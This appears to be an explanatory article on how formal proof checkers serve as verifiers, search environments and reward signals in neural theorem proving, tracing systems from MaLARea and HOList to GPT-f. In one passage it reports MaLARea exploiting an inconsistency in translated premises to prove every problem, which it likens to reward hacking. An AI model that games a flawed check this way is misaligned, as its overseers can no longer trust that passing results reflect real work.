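# Formal proof checkers as verifiers and reward signals in neural theorem proving

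## What does a proof checker do, and how can a model learn from one?

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. It is part of a proof assistant, the software in which people (and now models) write such proofs. Widely used proof assistants include Lean, Metamath, Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly called Coq). Several descend from 1970s research on verifying computer programs, and mathematicians later adopted them for their own theorems.

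Since the late 2010s, researchers have also connected proof checkers to neural networks, in a field called neural theorem proving. The network writes a proof, or a piece of one, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Researchers use the verdict to select good proofs, steer a search or train the network further. In November 2026, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how Lean users rushed to run it through a checker that Breitner had just created.

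### Statements, proofs and goals

The proof in a journal article is informal. Its author writes in ordinary language mixed with symbols, skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, and relies on referees to notice gaps. A formal proof includes every step, as a finite sequence of formulas in which each formula is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier formulas. Checking it takes patience but no insight. For example, a reader of the proofs on the Metamath site can confirm that one string of symbols follows from earlier ones without knowing what any of the symbols mean.

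In a proof assistant, a theorem's statement and its proof are separate pieces of text. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a Lean definition that looks just like this theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition still compiles because a false statement can be well-formed, but any attempted proof of it would fail to compile.

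The opposite mistake, translating a hard theorem into an easy one, is harder to catch because the easy one may have a valid proof, which the checker will accept. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

People and programs usually build formal proofs backwards, from the statement towards things already proved. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof. A tactic is a command that either closes a goal or replaces it with subgoals that together imply it. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

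Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's prover GPT-f, work through a very small case in Metamath. The goal is 3 + 2 = 5. Metamath's library contains a theorem on the transitivity of equality: from A = B and B = C, conclude A = C. To use it, one matches its conclusion to the goal, so that A becomes 3 + 2 and C becomes 5. That leaves B open. The proof in the library puts 4 + 1 there, which produces two subgoals:

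- 3 + 2 = 4 + 1
- 4 + 1 = 5

The definition of 5 proves the lower one immediately. The upper one takes a few more steps of the same kind, which rewrite 2 as 1 + 1, regroup 3 + (1 + 1) as (3 + 1) + 1, and replace 3 + 1 with 4. Every branch now ends in a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and the tree of steps is the proof.

The only hard part is choosing B. Matching fixes A and C mechanically, but the term 4 + 1 appears nowhere in the goal, so the prover has to come up with it. Polu and Sutskever give this as their reason for using a language model, which can generate new terms. Metamath's rule also allows bad choices, such as setting B to 7, which leaves the subgoals 3 + 2 = 7 and 7 = 5. Both are false, so that branch can't lead to a proof. The step is still valid because the goal would follow if both subgoals held, and a checker doesn't flag valid steps that are useless.

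### Why the verdict is reliable, and why it is cheap

A modern proof assistant is too large a program for anyone to vouch for all of its code, so its designers allow only a small trusted core, the kernel, to certify theorems. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, trace the idea to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system based on an insight of the computer scientist Robin Milner. In LCF, a theorem is a value of a special data type, and only the logic's inference rules can create such a value. A tactic, which lies outside the kernel, takes a goal and returns subgoals, together with a function that should turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. If the tactic has a bug, the function fails to produce that theorem but does not create a false one.

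A tactic can be experimental or carelessly written without compromising the theorems the system accepts, because the kernel checks the proofs it produces. The same is true of a neural network that proposes proof steps, even if most of its proposals are wrong. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) relied on this check when they connected a model to Lean. They called the kernel after each tactic because Lean's tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs.

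Proof checkers differ in whether they keep a proof after the kernel has accepted it. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that LCF-style systems, including his own Isabelle, carry out each low-level step and then discard it. This saves a lot of memory, but a sceptic has to trust the kernel. Systems that meet the de Bruijn criterion, such as Rocq, store the full low-level proof, so a sceptic can write a small independent program to recheck it.

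Lean and Metamath both allow such rechecking, and their users do it in the hope that independently written checkers will rarely share a bug. Five verifiers in five programming languages routinely check the main Metamath library, and one of them is about 300 lines of Python. After AI tools had helped expose bugs in Lean's official kernel, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now ships with four other kernels as well.

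Checking a proof takes little computation because the kernel only has to compare each step of an existing proof with the rules. By de Moura's figures, one of the new kernels checks all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Very large proofs can still require a lot of memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and according to the Xena post, its writer ran out of memory trying to compile the proof, then borrowed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

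Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether a proof exists. In practice, the difficulty is the number of choices at each step. A chess position offers a few dozen moves, but Lample and colleagues point out that a goal admits an unlimited number of tactics. Each tactic can also create several subgoals, all of which need proofs. Even with 32 candidate tactics at each step, there are 32¹⁰, or about a million billion, sequences of ten steps.

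Polu and Sutskever needed about 1,000 hours of GPU time to run four searches on each of roughly 1,000 theorems, or about an hour per theorem. Nearly all of that time went to generating candidate steps rather than checking them. This imbalance suits machine learning well, because a model can make thousands of bad guesses if judging each one exactly takes almost no computation.

### Metamath, Lean and Isabelle

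Metamath has a single rule, substitution. Each step in a proof cites an axiom or an earlier theorem and lists what to put in place of its variables, as in the example above. This makes proofs long. Polu and Sutskever estimate that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times as long as the informal text behind it, against one to three times for Lean, Rocq or HOL Light. The proofs they generated for sums of 18-digit numbers averaged 94 steps, where other systems typically need one tactic. They still chose Metamath because its verifier takes only a few hundred lines of code, and because each goal, together with the list of theorems already proved, gives the model a full description of the current proof state.

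Lean has powerful tactics. Lample and colleagues give the example of proving that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` splits the goal into the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The case k = 0 is the assumption n ≤ m, so the tactic `exact` closes it. In the other case, a rewriting tactic removes the "+ 1" from both sides, which leaves the induction hypothesis, and `exact` closes that too. The proof takes four commands. Other tactics automate entire kinds of argument. For example, `norm_num` proves numerical facts such as 3 + 2 = 5, and `linarith` finds contradictions among inequalities. Taylor (2026), who uses Lean mainly for Mathlib, writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

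Isabelle keeps Milner's architecture and adds a lot of automatic proof search. Its Sledgehammer tool passes a goal to external automated provers, and its proof language, Isar, is designed to make proofs readable to people. A model can therefore sketch the main steps of an argument and leave the gaps to the automation.

### Three uses of a checker

Researchers can use a checker to filter finished proofs. The model writes complete proofs, perhaps a hundred for one theorem, and the checker tests each one. Even if only one is correct, the user receives it. This method suits whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a proof in one pass without feedback from the proof assistant after each tactic.

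A checker can also serve as the environment for a proof search. The model proposes one tactic at a time, and the proof assistant returns either an error or the new subgoals. A search program then decides which open goal to work on next. In the Metamath example, the search would receive the subgoals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5 as soon as the model suggested 4 + 1. It could immediately drop any suggestion that broke the rules.

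Finally, researchers can use the verdict as a source of reward in training, which changes the model itself. Proofs that pass become training examples or earn a reward, so the model becomes more likely to write proofs that pass. Tan (2026), in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, argues that checkers benefit language models when researchers use them for reward, feedback and search control, not merely to check proofs.

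Most well-known provers combine these uses, which makes their results easy to misread. Filtering proofs with the checker gives the user better proofs but doesn't change the model. A rise in the number of theorems proved may therefore come from more attempts, better search or learning, and only an experiment that varies one of these while holding the other two fixed can isolate its effect.

### The vocabulary of learning

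The policy is the model that proposes tactics or whole proofs. For the goal 3 + 2 = 5, a good policy might assign a probability of 60% to the transitivity step with 4 + 1 and a probability near zero to the same step with 7.

A value function, which Lample and colleagues call the critic, is a learned estimate of how likely a goal is to end up proved. It can flag an unpromising goal, which the checker cannot do. A well-trained value function would score 4 + 1 = 5 close to 1 and 7 = 5 close to 0, so the search would avoid the second branch. Proving a goal requires proving all of its subgoals, so GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search both multiply the subgoals' estimates. For example, two subgoals scored 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45 for the pair. The value function is trained on data from earlier searches, in which the proof assistant confirmed which goals the prover proved.

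A verifier is anything that evaluates a model's output, whether an exact program like a proof checker or a learned model that can make mistakes. Verifier-driven training means training a model on its own outputs after a verifier has filtered or scored them. Its simplest form is expert iteration, which repeatedly searches for solutions, keeps those that pass and trains the model on them. Suppose a model tries to prove 1,000 statements and proves 200. The researchers add those 200 proofs to its training data and retrain it. The new model proves 260, and the cycle starts again.

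In reinforcement learning, which is the broader idea, a model acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a policy writes eight proofs of one theorem and the checker accepts two. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and the update makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely and proofs like the rejected ones less likely. Expert iteration, by contrast, usually discards failed proofs when it trains the policy, though many authors count it as a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program, rather than a person or a learned model, decides whether an answer earns reward.

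Most tasks people give a language model have no equivalent of a proof checker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, usually by using a second model trained to predict those preferences. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI whose work people cannot easily judge.

Researchers commonly report a prover's results as pass@k, the share of problems that it solves in at least one of k attempts. The score depends heavily on k. A model with a 2% chance of proving a certain theorem in one attempt has about a 73% chance of proving it in 64, if the attempts are independent. In formal mathematics, the checker finds any valid proof among the 64 attempts, so pass@64 reflects what a user would get if they can run that many. In many other fields, a high pass@64 would be of little practical use because someone would still have to find the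 good answer.

This literature often uses two benchmarks. miniF2F contains 488 competition problems stated in formal language. Half are for validation, which developers use to compare versions of a system, and half are for the final test. PutnamBench consists of formalized problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. In both, the prover receives a formal statement and must supply a proof, which the proof checker grades.

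## Who first trained models on a checker's verdicts, and why?

Who came first depends on whether an automated theorem prover counts as a checker. Such a prover, for example E or SPASS, takes a statement and a list of premises (facts it may use) and searches for a proof without human help. Whether it finds one is a verdict of sorts. The earliest well-known system to train in a loop on proofs found by other programs is MaLARea (Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning), which the computer scientist Josef Urban started in 2007, more than a decade before GPT-f. MaLARea used automated provers rather than proof assistants. Researchers began using neural networks in 2016 and added proof assistants to the training loop in 2019.

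### MaLARea's loop

Urban had translated the library of Mizar, a proof assistant from the 1970s, into first-order logic, the language of automated provers. The library held tens of thousands of theorems, and the proof of a new one might need any of the earlier ones. Provers of the time usually failed when given thousands of premises at once, so using them required first selecting the few relevant premises, a task called premise selection.

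Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil (2014), in *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5*, describe how MaLARea learned to do it. The system starts with an empty store of proofs and repeats three steps:

1. A learner, originally a simple statistical method called naive Bayes, ranks the premises for each unproved statement, based on the statement's symbols and on earlier proofs.
2. The provers try each statement with different numbers of top-ranked premises and different time limits.
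3. When a prover succeeds, the premises it used become new training data for the learner.

Some failed proof attempts are useful too. A prover may find a countermodel, a mathematical structure in which the premises hold but the statement doesn't, which shows that the premises aren't enough to prove it.

Urban and Vyskočil (2012), in *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field*, explain what the prover's verdict adds to ordinary machine learning. The usual test of a premise selector compares its choices with those in the human proof and counts a different, better set as a mistake. A prover can show that the choice was right by completing a proof with it. In a 2005 experiment, before MaLARea, 329 of the 2,408 proofs found with learned premise selection used fewer premises than the human versions.

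CASC, the main competition for automated provers, suited MaLARea poorly because its rules had largely prohibited carrying knowledge from one problem to the next. A more suitable division opened in 2008, but later changes left so few problems to learn from that MaLARea did not compete from 2009 to 2011. In 2013, when training problems were available again, it solved 239 of 750 problems, while the runner-up solved 135. Premise selection was not the only reason for this result, because MaLARea also used search strategies that a separate program had evolved for the prover E. In a 2012 competition, it solved 257 of 400 problems with those strategies and 214 without them.

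### Neural networks learn from finished proofs

The first large neural experiments, reported in *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016), trained networks to predict whether a given premise would help to prove a given statement. The training data came from 32,524 Mizar theorems for which automated provers had already found proofs. The data left out the human proofs because earlier experiments had shown that a learner with enough machine-found proofs does better without them. Unlike earlier work, DeepMath did not feed the new proofs it made possible back into training.

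E proved 67.9% of the test theorems when the best combination of networks chose the premises, compared with 65.1% for an older method that used hand-designed features. That is a small gain for a lot of computation. But the two approaches proved rather different theorems, and one of the networks and the older method together proved 74.25%.

*Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017) added a neural network to the theorem prover E. E keeps a pool of clauses (simple logical statements), repeatedly picks one, and derives its consequences. The network scored each clause by how likely it was to appear in the final proof. It was trained on clauses from past proof searches, with those used in the proof as positive examples and the rest as negative ones.

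E could carry out hundreds or thousands of steps in the time the network took to evaluate one clause, so the network helped for 20 minutes and then E's fast built-in rules had 10 minutes to finish. The experiments produced proofs of 1,866 theorems, or 7.36% of the 25,361 that no earlier automated attempt had proved. More accurate networks did not always lead to more proofs. The most accurate network run in E was right about 81.5% of clauses and led to 997 of these proofs, while a faster one with 80.3% accuracy led to 1,101.

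Two other systems of the period learned mainly from proofs by people. Whalen's *Holophrasm* (2016) used three networks to prove theorems in Metamath: one to choose a theorem to apply, one to invent missing terms (such as the 4 + 1 in the proof of 3 + 2 = 5), and one to estimate whether a goal was provable. The system proved 14% of its test theorems. Researchers at Google later described Holophrasm as reinforcement learning, but Whalen describes supervised training. The network that judged goals was also trained on wrong steps generated by the other two networks. These steps were labeled wrong because they were absent from the known proofs, not because a checker had rejected them, so some of the resulting goals may have been provable.

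*TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018) recorded which tactics people had used on which goals in the proof assistant HOL4. For each new goal, its tree search first tried the tactics used on the most similar recorded goals. It proved 66.4% of 7,164 library theorems within 60 seconds each, compared with 34.5% for the automated prover E. The team decided against reinforcement learning with neural networks, which DeepMind had used in its Go program AlphaGo Zero, because they considered it computationally demanding and not yet proven effective for their problem.

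### Reinforcement learning joins the loop

Some of the same researchers tried reinforcement learning that year in a simpler prover. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, took leanCoP, an automated prover whose core fits in seven lines of code, and removed the rules that made its search systematic. What remained picked legal steps at random. They then treated each step as a move in a game and added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and spends more time on those that look good. The resulting system, rlCoP, chose at each point the step i with the highest value of

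wᵢ/nᵢ + c · pᵢ · √(ln N / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times the search has tried the step, wᵢ is the total reward that followed, N is the number of visits to the current position, pᵢ is the policy's probability for the step, and c is a constant, which they set to 2. The left-hand term favours steps with a high average reward, and the right-hand term favours steps that the policy rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. If N is 100, a step with 10 visits, a total reward of 6 and a probability of 0.5 scores about 1.28. A step with 2 visits, a total reward of 0.4 and a probability of 0.4 scores about 1.41, so the search tries it next despite its lower average reward.

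After each round of proof attempts, rlCoP trained a policy on how often the search had taken each step, and a value function on whether the attempt had ended in a proof. The value function's target was 0 for positions from failed attempts and near 1 for positions from successful ones, decreasing slightly with distance from the end of the proof. Both models were ensembles of decision trees; neural networks had done no better in brief trials.

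The team trained rlCoP on 29,272 Mizar problems and tested it on 3,252 others. With a limit of 200,000 steps per problem, the random prover solved 431 of the test problems, tree search without learning solved 804, and a standard version of leanCoP solved 1,143. After five rounds of learning, rlCoP solved 1,624, 42% more than the standard leanCoP.

The learned guidance made each step about four times slower, so the guided prover used more time for the same number of steps. That extra time probably doesn't explain the result, because giving the standard prover 20 times as many steps increased the number it solved across all the problems by only about 20%.

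The following year, *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) connected a neural network to HOL Light, the proof assistant in which mathematicians had formalized much of the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. For each goal, the network ranked 41 tactics and the earlier theorems that a tactic could take as arguments. Training began with human proofs. The prover then attempted 2,000 randomly chosen theorems in every round, and its successful proofs joined the training data. HOList appears to be the first system to train a neural network on its own successes in a proof assistant.

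The best network trained only on human proofs proved 32.65% of the validation theorems, and the best loop proved 38.9%. This gap slightly overstates the loop's effect, because the 38.9% version also ranked theorems separately for each tactic. A loop without that change proved 36.3%.

### Doing without human proofs

HOList still needed human proofs to get started. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) removed them. A typical proof step had about 10,000 possible premises, and an untrained network almost never picked the right ones. Without new proofs, the system had no new training data, and it stalled at 7.0% of theorems proved.

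They solved this by adding premises that shared unusual symbols with the goal, which they selected using a standard formula from document search. Most of these were irrelevant, but HOL Light's tactics could still work with some irrelevant premises. One of its main automatic tactics succeeded in 97% of cases with four random extra premises, but in only 6% with 32. After each success, the system removed premises one at a time, kept those the proof needed, and used the discarded ones as negative examples.

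| Training data | Extra premises added? | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs only | No | 49.95% |
| The system's own proofs only | No | 7.0% |
| The system's own proofs only | Yes | 56.3% |
| Both | No | 59.5% |
| Both | Yes | 59.9% |

The system trained without human proofs thus beat pure imitation, but each run took more than 25 years of processor time. The run with the 7.0% result had equally reliable verdicts, but it succeeded too rarely to learn from them. The process also still relied on people, who had written the 10,214 training theorems, ordered them so that earlier ones help with later ones, and programmed the tactics.

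### What came from board games

MaLARea was learning from its own proofs almost a decade before AlphaGo, so that idea did not come from Go. The game programs contributed a way to guide individual steps, with a policy and a value function that steer a tree search and then train on its results. Kaliszyk and colleagues call the advances in Go and other board games an obvious inspiration for rlCoP. They also tried the step-selection formula from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, and found that it made practically no difference.

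The term "expert iteration" comes from Anthony, Tian and Barber's *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which applied the method to the board game Hex. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate the moves of a slow tree search, the expert, and then guides the next search, making it stronger. DeepMind published a very similar method for Go later that year. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's follow-up to GPT-f, credits expert iteration to DeepMind's 2017 work, but the Hex paper came out some months earlier.

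The method changed when it was applied to mathematics. In Hex, the search recommends a move in every position, so the network always has something to imitate. Most attempts to prove a hard theorem produce no proof, so OpenAI's version trains the model on the proofs that succeed. Self-play was also hard to adapt. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but Polu and colleagues point out that a prover faces a fixed set of statements, which may all be too hard.

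### The reasons researchers gave

Some researchers wanted more reliable mathematics and software. Alemi and colleagues cite computer chips, transit systems and financial infrastructure, and argue that "the correctness of many of these systems can be reduced to mathematical proofs". Writing formal proofs by hand took too much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years, and that of the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory about twice as long. HOList's long-term goal was likewise to automate the formalization of large theories.

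Lample and colleagues begin their paper on HyperTree Proof Search with the problems of peer review. Some proofs have become so complex that few specialists can check them, and errors have survived for years. Formal proofs would solve this, but mathematicians rarely write them because it takes so much effort. The Chinese company DeepSeek opened its first prover paper, in 2024, with the same concern and added that a shortage of formal training data was holding language models back.

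Others were more interested in AI than in theorems. Urban and Vyskočil list benefits for proof assistants and automated provers, but call the benefits for general AI "the strongest long-term motivation for this kind of work". They argue that people combine guesses from experience with strict deduction, but that the two branches of AI that study these skills had learned little from each other. A formal library is large enough for a program to learn from and precise enough for the program to check its guesses.

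OpenAI's reasons were similar. Polu and Sutskever described theorem proving as a test bed for reasoning, a weakness of language models at the time. They expected that "an advance in theorem proving is also an advance in reasoning more broadly". A fast checker also made it practical to study search and to generate training data automatically in a field where good data was scarce. Two years later, Polu and colleagues added that strong results in mathematics would mean more than results in games and might carry over to practical work such as software verification.

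Christian Szegedy, who worked on DeepMath and HOList, made the most ambitious case in a 2020 essay, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*. Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Szegedy argued that a system could learn general reasoning by translating the mathematical literature and proving what it had translated, and that this would benefit software as well as mathematics. The 2025 paper on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, similarly presents formal mathematics as a place where an agent can learn from grounded experience, meaning attempts that Lean has checked, instead of relying mostly on human examples.

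### Was supervising AI one of the reasons?

None of the introductions to these theorem-proving papers, from MaLARea to AlphaProof, gives supervising AI as a reason for the work. Many of the groups wanted results that people could trust, which is a different aim. A mathematician who distrusts referees wants to know whether a theorem is true, regardless of whether a person or a program wrote the proof. Someone who wants to supervise AI is worried about the system itself, including what it does when nobody can judge its work.

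The two aims can still lead to the same engineering. In the HOList paper, Bansal and colleagues built a tool that passes every finished proof back through HOL Light's kernel of about 400 lines, so that nobody has to trust the search. An oversight researcher might have designed the same tool, but the paper's stated concern was that an ordinary bug could make the prover accept false theorems.

In 2007, Urban's system MaLARea quickly solved every problem in a set exported from Isabelle, including some that were supposed to be hard. Paulson traced this to a deliberate simplification in the translation, which had made the premises inconsistent. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, and once MaLARea had found this one, its learner steered the provers towards it even in problems where an ordinary search would have missed it. Today many people would call this reward hacking, a problem that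 worries safety researchers, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test. Urban and Vyskočil discuss it as a problem of keeping knowledge consistent when moving it between systems.

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote DeepMath and the paper on guiding E while at Google, then moved to OpenAI and became the first author of *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The paper proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who may be able to follow the argument even if they couldn't find the answer alone. Its theory starts from proof checking. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking short proofs. With two ideal debaters, the same judge could settle problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger.

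Work on provers may well have shaped the idea in the debate paper, but a shared author is weak evidence for that, and even weaker evidence that the idea influenced work on provers. DeepMath came out two years before the debate paper, and its six authors, who claimed equal credit, wrote about chips and formalization.

A few safety researchers had used proof assistants before DeepMath, though not to train models. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Ramana Kumar, later a co-author of TacticToe, used HOL4 to study how a system could verify a replacement for itself. However, the people who trained models on provers' verdicts in those years did not present the training as a way to supervise AI.

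Broader proposals came after GPT-f. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that powerful AI should have to supply proofs that its code and hardware meet human requirements, since a simple program can check a proof no matter how capable its author is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, generalised this kind of idea into a framework with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of safety, and a verifier that certifies the AI system meets the specification in that model. The theorem to prove is then about the AI's own behaviour, and someone must first write a sufficiently accurate model of the world, which no theorem prover in this history had needed.

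## How did GPT-f learn from the proofs it found?

GPT-f, which OpenAI presented in September 2020, combined a language model with a search program and a Metamath checker. It searched for proofs of the training theorems and learned from the results. The proofs it found became new examples for the policy, and the goals it visited, whether proved or not, became examples for a value function. In the larger of the two models trained this way, nearly all the benefit came from the value function. In a second paper, in 2022, OpenAI ran a longer loop of search and training in Lean and compared it with search alone.

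### How GPT-f searched

Polu and Sutskever extracted about 3 million proof steps from the roughly 38,000 proofs in Metamath's main library, and set aside about 1,000 theorems each for validation and testing. They wrote each step as a line of text: the word GOAL, the goal, the word PROOFSTEP, and the next step in the library's proof. The model, whose main version had 774 million parameters, learned to complete the line. Given the goal 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it had to write out the theorem on the transitivity of equality and the substitutions for A, B and C.

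The model wrote the theorem's full statement instead of its name. As Polu explained in *GPT-f paper* (2020), a discussion thread on the Lean community's chat server, the kernel searched the library for that statement and rejected the step if it wasn't there. His team was also testing a more permissive rule that would add the unknown theorem to the list of things to prove, but the published results don't use it.

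A search began with the theorem to be proved as the only goal in a queue. The program took the first goal from the queue and sampled 32 tactics for it from the model. It removed duplicates, and the kernel rejected any tactic that didn't match the goal. The program then added the subgoals of the remaining tactics to the queue. It stopped if it had found no proof after expanding 128 goals. In the standard evaluation, it ran four searches for each theorem.

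At first, the queue's order depended only on the policy. Each goal's priority was the product of the probabilities of the tactics leading to it, which the program computed by adding logarithms. A goal reached through tactics with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 has a priority of 0.2, so the search tries it after a goal reached through a single tactic with a probability of 0.3. Each extra step lowers the priority, so the search tends to try many shallow goals before any deep ones.

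A proof could only use theorems that came earlier in the library than the one being proved. Without this rule, a prover could sometimes cite a later theorem that makes the problem easy. Polu estimated that dropping the rule makes a difference of two or three percentage points.

### What the value function added

The policy's probabilities reflect how natural the steps so far are, but not how hard the remaining goals are. An obvious tactic can lead to a goal that the prover cannot prove. Polu and Sutskever therefore also trained the same network to take a goal and predict the letter P if an earlier search had proved it, or N if not. They used the probability of P to estimate how provable the goal was.

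A proved goal was labeled P even if the final proof didn't use it. An N was less informative because it meant only that the search had ended without a proof, and some of those goals were provable.

To rank a goal g, the program multiplied the estimates for all the subgoals that came from the same tactic:

V(g) = f(g₁) · f(g₂) · … · f(gₙ)

Here g₁ to gₙ are those subgoals, including g, and f is the network's estimate for each. Suppose one tactic produces two subgoals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, giving each a score of 0.45, and another tactic produces a single subgoal with an estimate of 0.6. The search tries the single subgoal first, even though the subgoal estimated at 0.9 is the easiest of the three. Proving that easy subgoal would be wasted work if the other one in the pair turned out to be impossible. The formula treats subgoals as independent, which is only roughly right, since one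 bad choice of term can make all of them unprovable.

After each round of searches over the roughly 36,000 training theorems, Polu and Sutskever combined the new proofs with the library's proofs, updated the P and N labels, and retrained the network on both tasks. They had to stop each training run early. A model that had overfitted the training theorems could still do well on new ones, but its predictions became overconfident and it explored less, which made the data for the next round worse.

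They ran only two rounds, because each took about 20,000 hours on V100 GPUs. Polu said that most of that time went to searching for proofs and about 500 to 1,000 hours to training the model. In the same thread, Jason Rute, a machine learning researcher, estimated that one round cost about $20,000 and doubted that anyone outside a large lab could build a comparable system.

### Where GPT-f's gains came from

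The largest single gain in training came from pretraining, before the model was trained on its own proofs. A 700-million-parameter model trained only on formal proofs proved 31.58% of the validation theorems. Pretraining on general web text raised this to 39.61%, and further pretraining on code, mathematics papers and a mathematics question-and-answer site raised it to 42.56%. Polu and Sutskever thought many of the features carried over from this text might be shallow, such as those related to syntax. They suspected that some went deeper, because pretraining on code alone helped slightly less than the mix that included mathematics.

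The loop then had these effects:

| Model and training data | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, found proofs only | 34.79% | 38.17% | 38.34% |
| 160 million parameters, found proofs and value function | 34.79% | 39.27% | 40.70% |
| 700 million parameters, found proofs only | 42.56% | 42.23% | 43.15% |
| 700 million parameters, found proofs and value function | 42.56% | 44.59% | 47.21% |

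The larger model gained only 0.6 points from two rounds of training on found proofs, which could be due to chance, while the smaller one gained 3.6 points. Perhaps the larger model's new proofs contained little that it hadn't already learned from the library. The value function had more training data because it also learned from goals that the search had failed to prove. It added another four points in the larger model.

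Searching for longer helped even more. With twice as many expansions per search, the final model proved 47.29% of the validation theorems in four attempts and 56.50% in 32. Each doubling of the attempts added less than the one before, from about four percentage points down to 2.5. Going from four to 32 attempts improved the result about twice as much as the two rounds of learning did, but each evaluation took eight times as much computation.

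The final model proved 56.22% of the test theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The best earlier result on Metamath was 21.16%, by MetaGen-IL. MetaGen-IL had only about 300,000 parameters and used much less computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-f's methods. A 160-million-parameter GPT-f reached 29.22% without pretraining, synthetic data or repeated training on the proofs it found.

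Christian Szegedy, who had worked on HOList at Google, wrote in the discussion thread that his group's prover proved 70% of its HOL Light theorems, or 67% without learning from human proofs. Each attempt took a few minutes of CPU time. The two libraries contain different theorems, so these figures don't show which prover was better. But the group had also tried using a transformer to write whole tactics, and found that it gave roughly similar results with much more computation.

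In a small experiment on arithmetic, the loop helped the model learn more from a few example proofs. Metamath has no tactic for sums, so Polu and Sutskever generated proofs of simple calculations and added them to the training data. Without them, the larger model proved 12 of 100 test statements about adding nine-digit numbers. With 100 addition proofs, it proved 76, and after two rounds of the loop, it proved 92. For division, the figures were 5, 32 and 47.

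### Shorter proofs for the Metamath library

Six months before the paper came out, Polu announced on the Metamath mailing list that GPT-f had found proofs much shorter than the ones in Metamath's library (*Deep Learning powered proof shortening*, Polu, 2020). His team at OpenAI had noticed them while testing the prover on theorems held out of its training data. The prover received only the theorems' statements, so it had not simply shortened the existing proofs.

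Alexander van der Vekens, a contributor to the library, looked at four of his own theorems. GPT-f had cut one proof from 33 steps to 16 and another from 16 to 10. He found that most of the reduction in each case came from one well-chosen theorem that the old proof hadn't used. The new proofs were also easier to follow. Another contributor soon found an even shorter proof of one of the other theorems.

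The library eventually accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs. Polu and Sutskever believed they were the first proofs by a deep learning system to enter a formal mathematics library. The proofs were useful, but they are little evidence of whether GPT-f could prove theorems that people had not. When a Metamath user suggested two harder geometry theorems, GPT-f failed to prove either over a weekend. One had a long proof, and the other depended on a lemma that hardly any other proof in the library uses. The model would have had to reproduce that lemma's exact statement.

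The paper's appendix has better evidence that the model could invent terms, an ability that was the main reason for using a language model. One theorem states that if n and (n + 1)/2 are both natural numbers, then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. The model supplied m = (n − 1)/2, an expression that appears nowhere in the goal, and proved that it works.

### A curriculum instead of an opponent

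In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), Han, Rute and colleagues moved GPT-f to Lean. They raised its success rate on held-out theorems from 32% to 48% by adding training tasks drawn from the low-level proofs that Lean's kernel checks. Polu and colleagues (2022) started from that system and studied how to sustain the cycle of finding proofs and training on them.

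Polu and colleagues argue that the opponent in self-play matters mainly because it provides a curriculum of problems that get harder as the player improves. A prover has only a fixed list of statements, and it is not at all obvious how a program could turn one that is too hard into an easier one to practise on.

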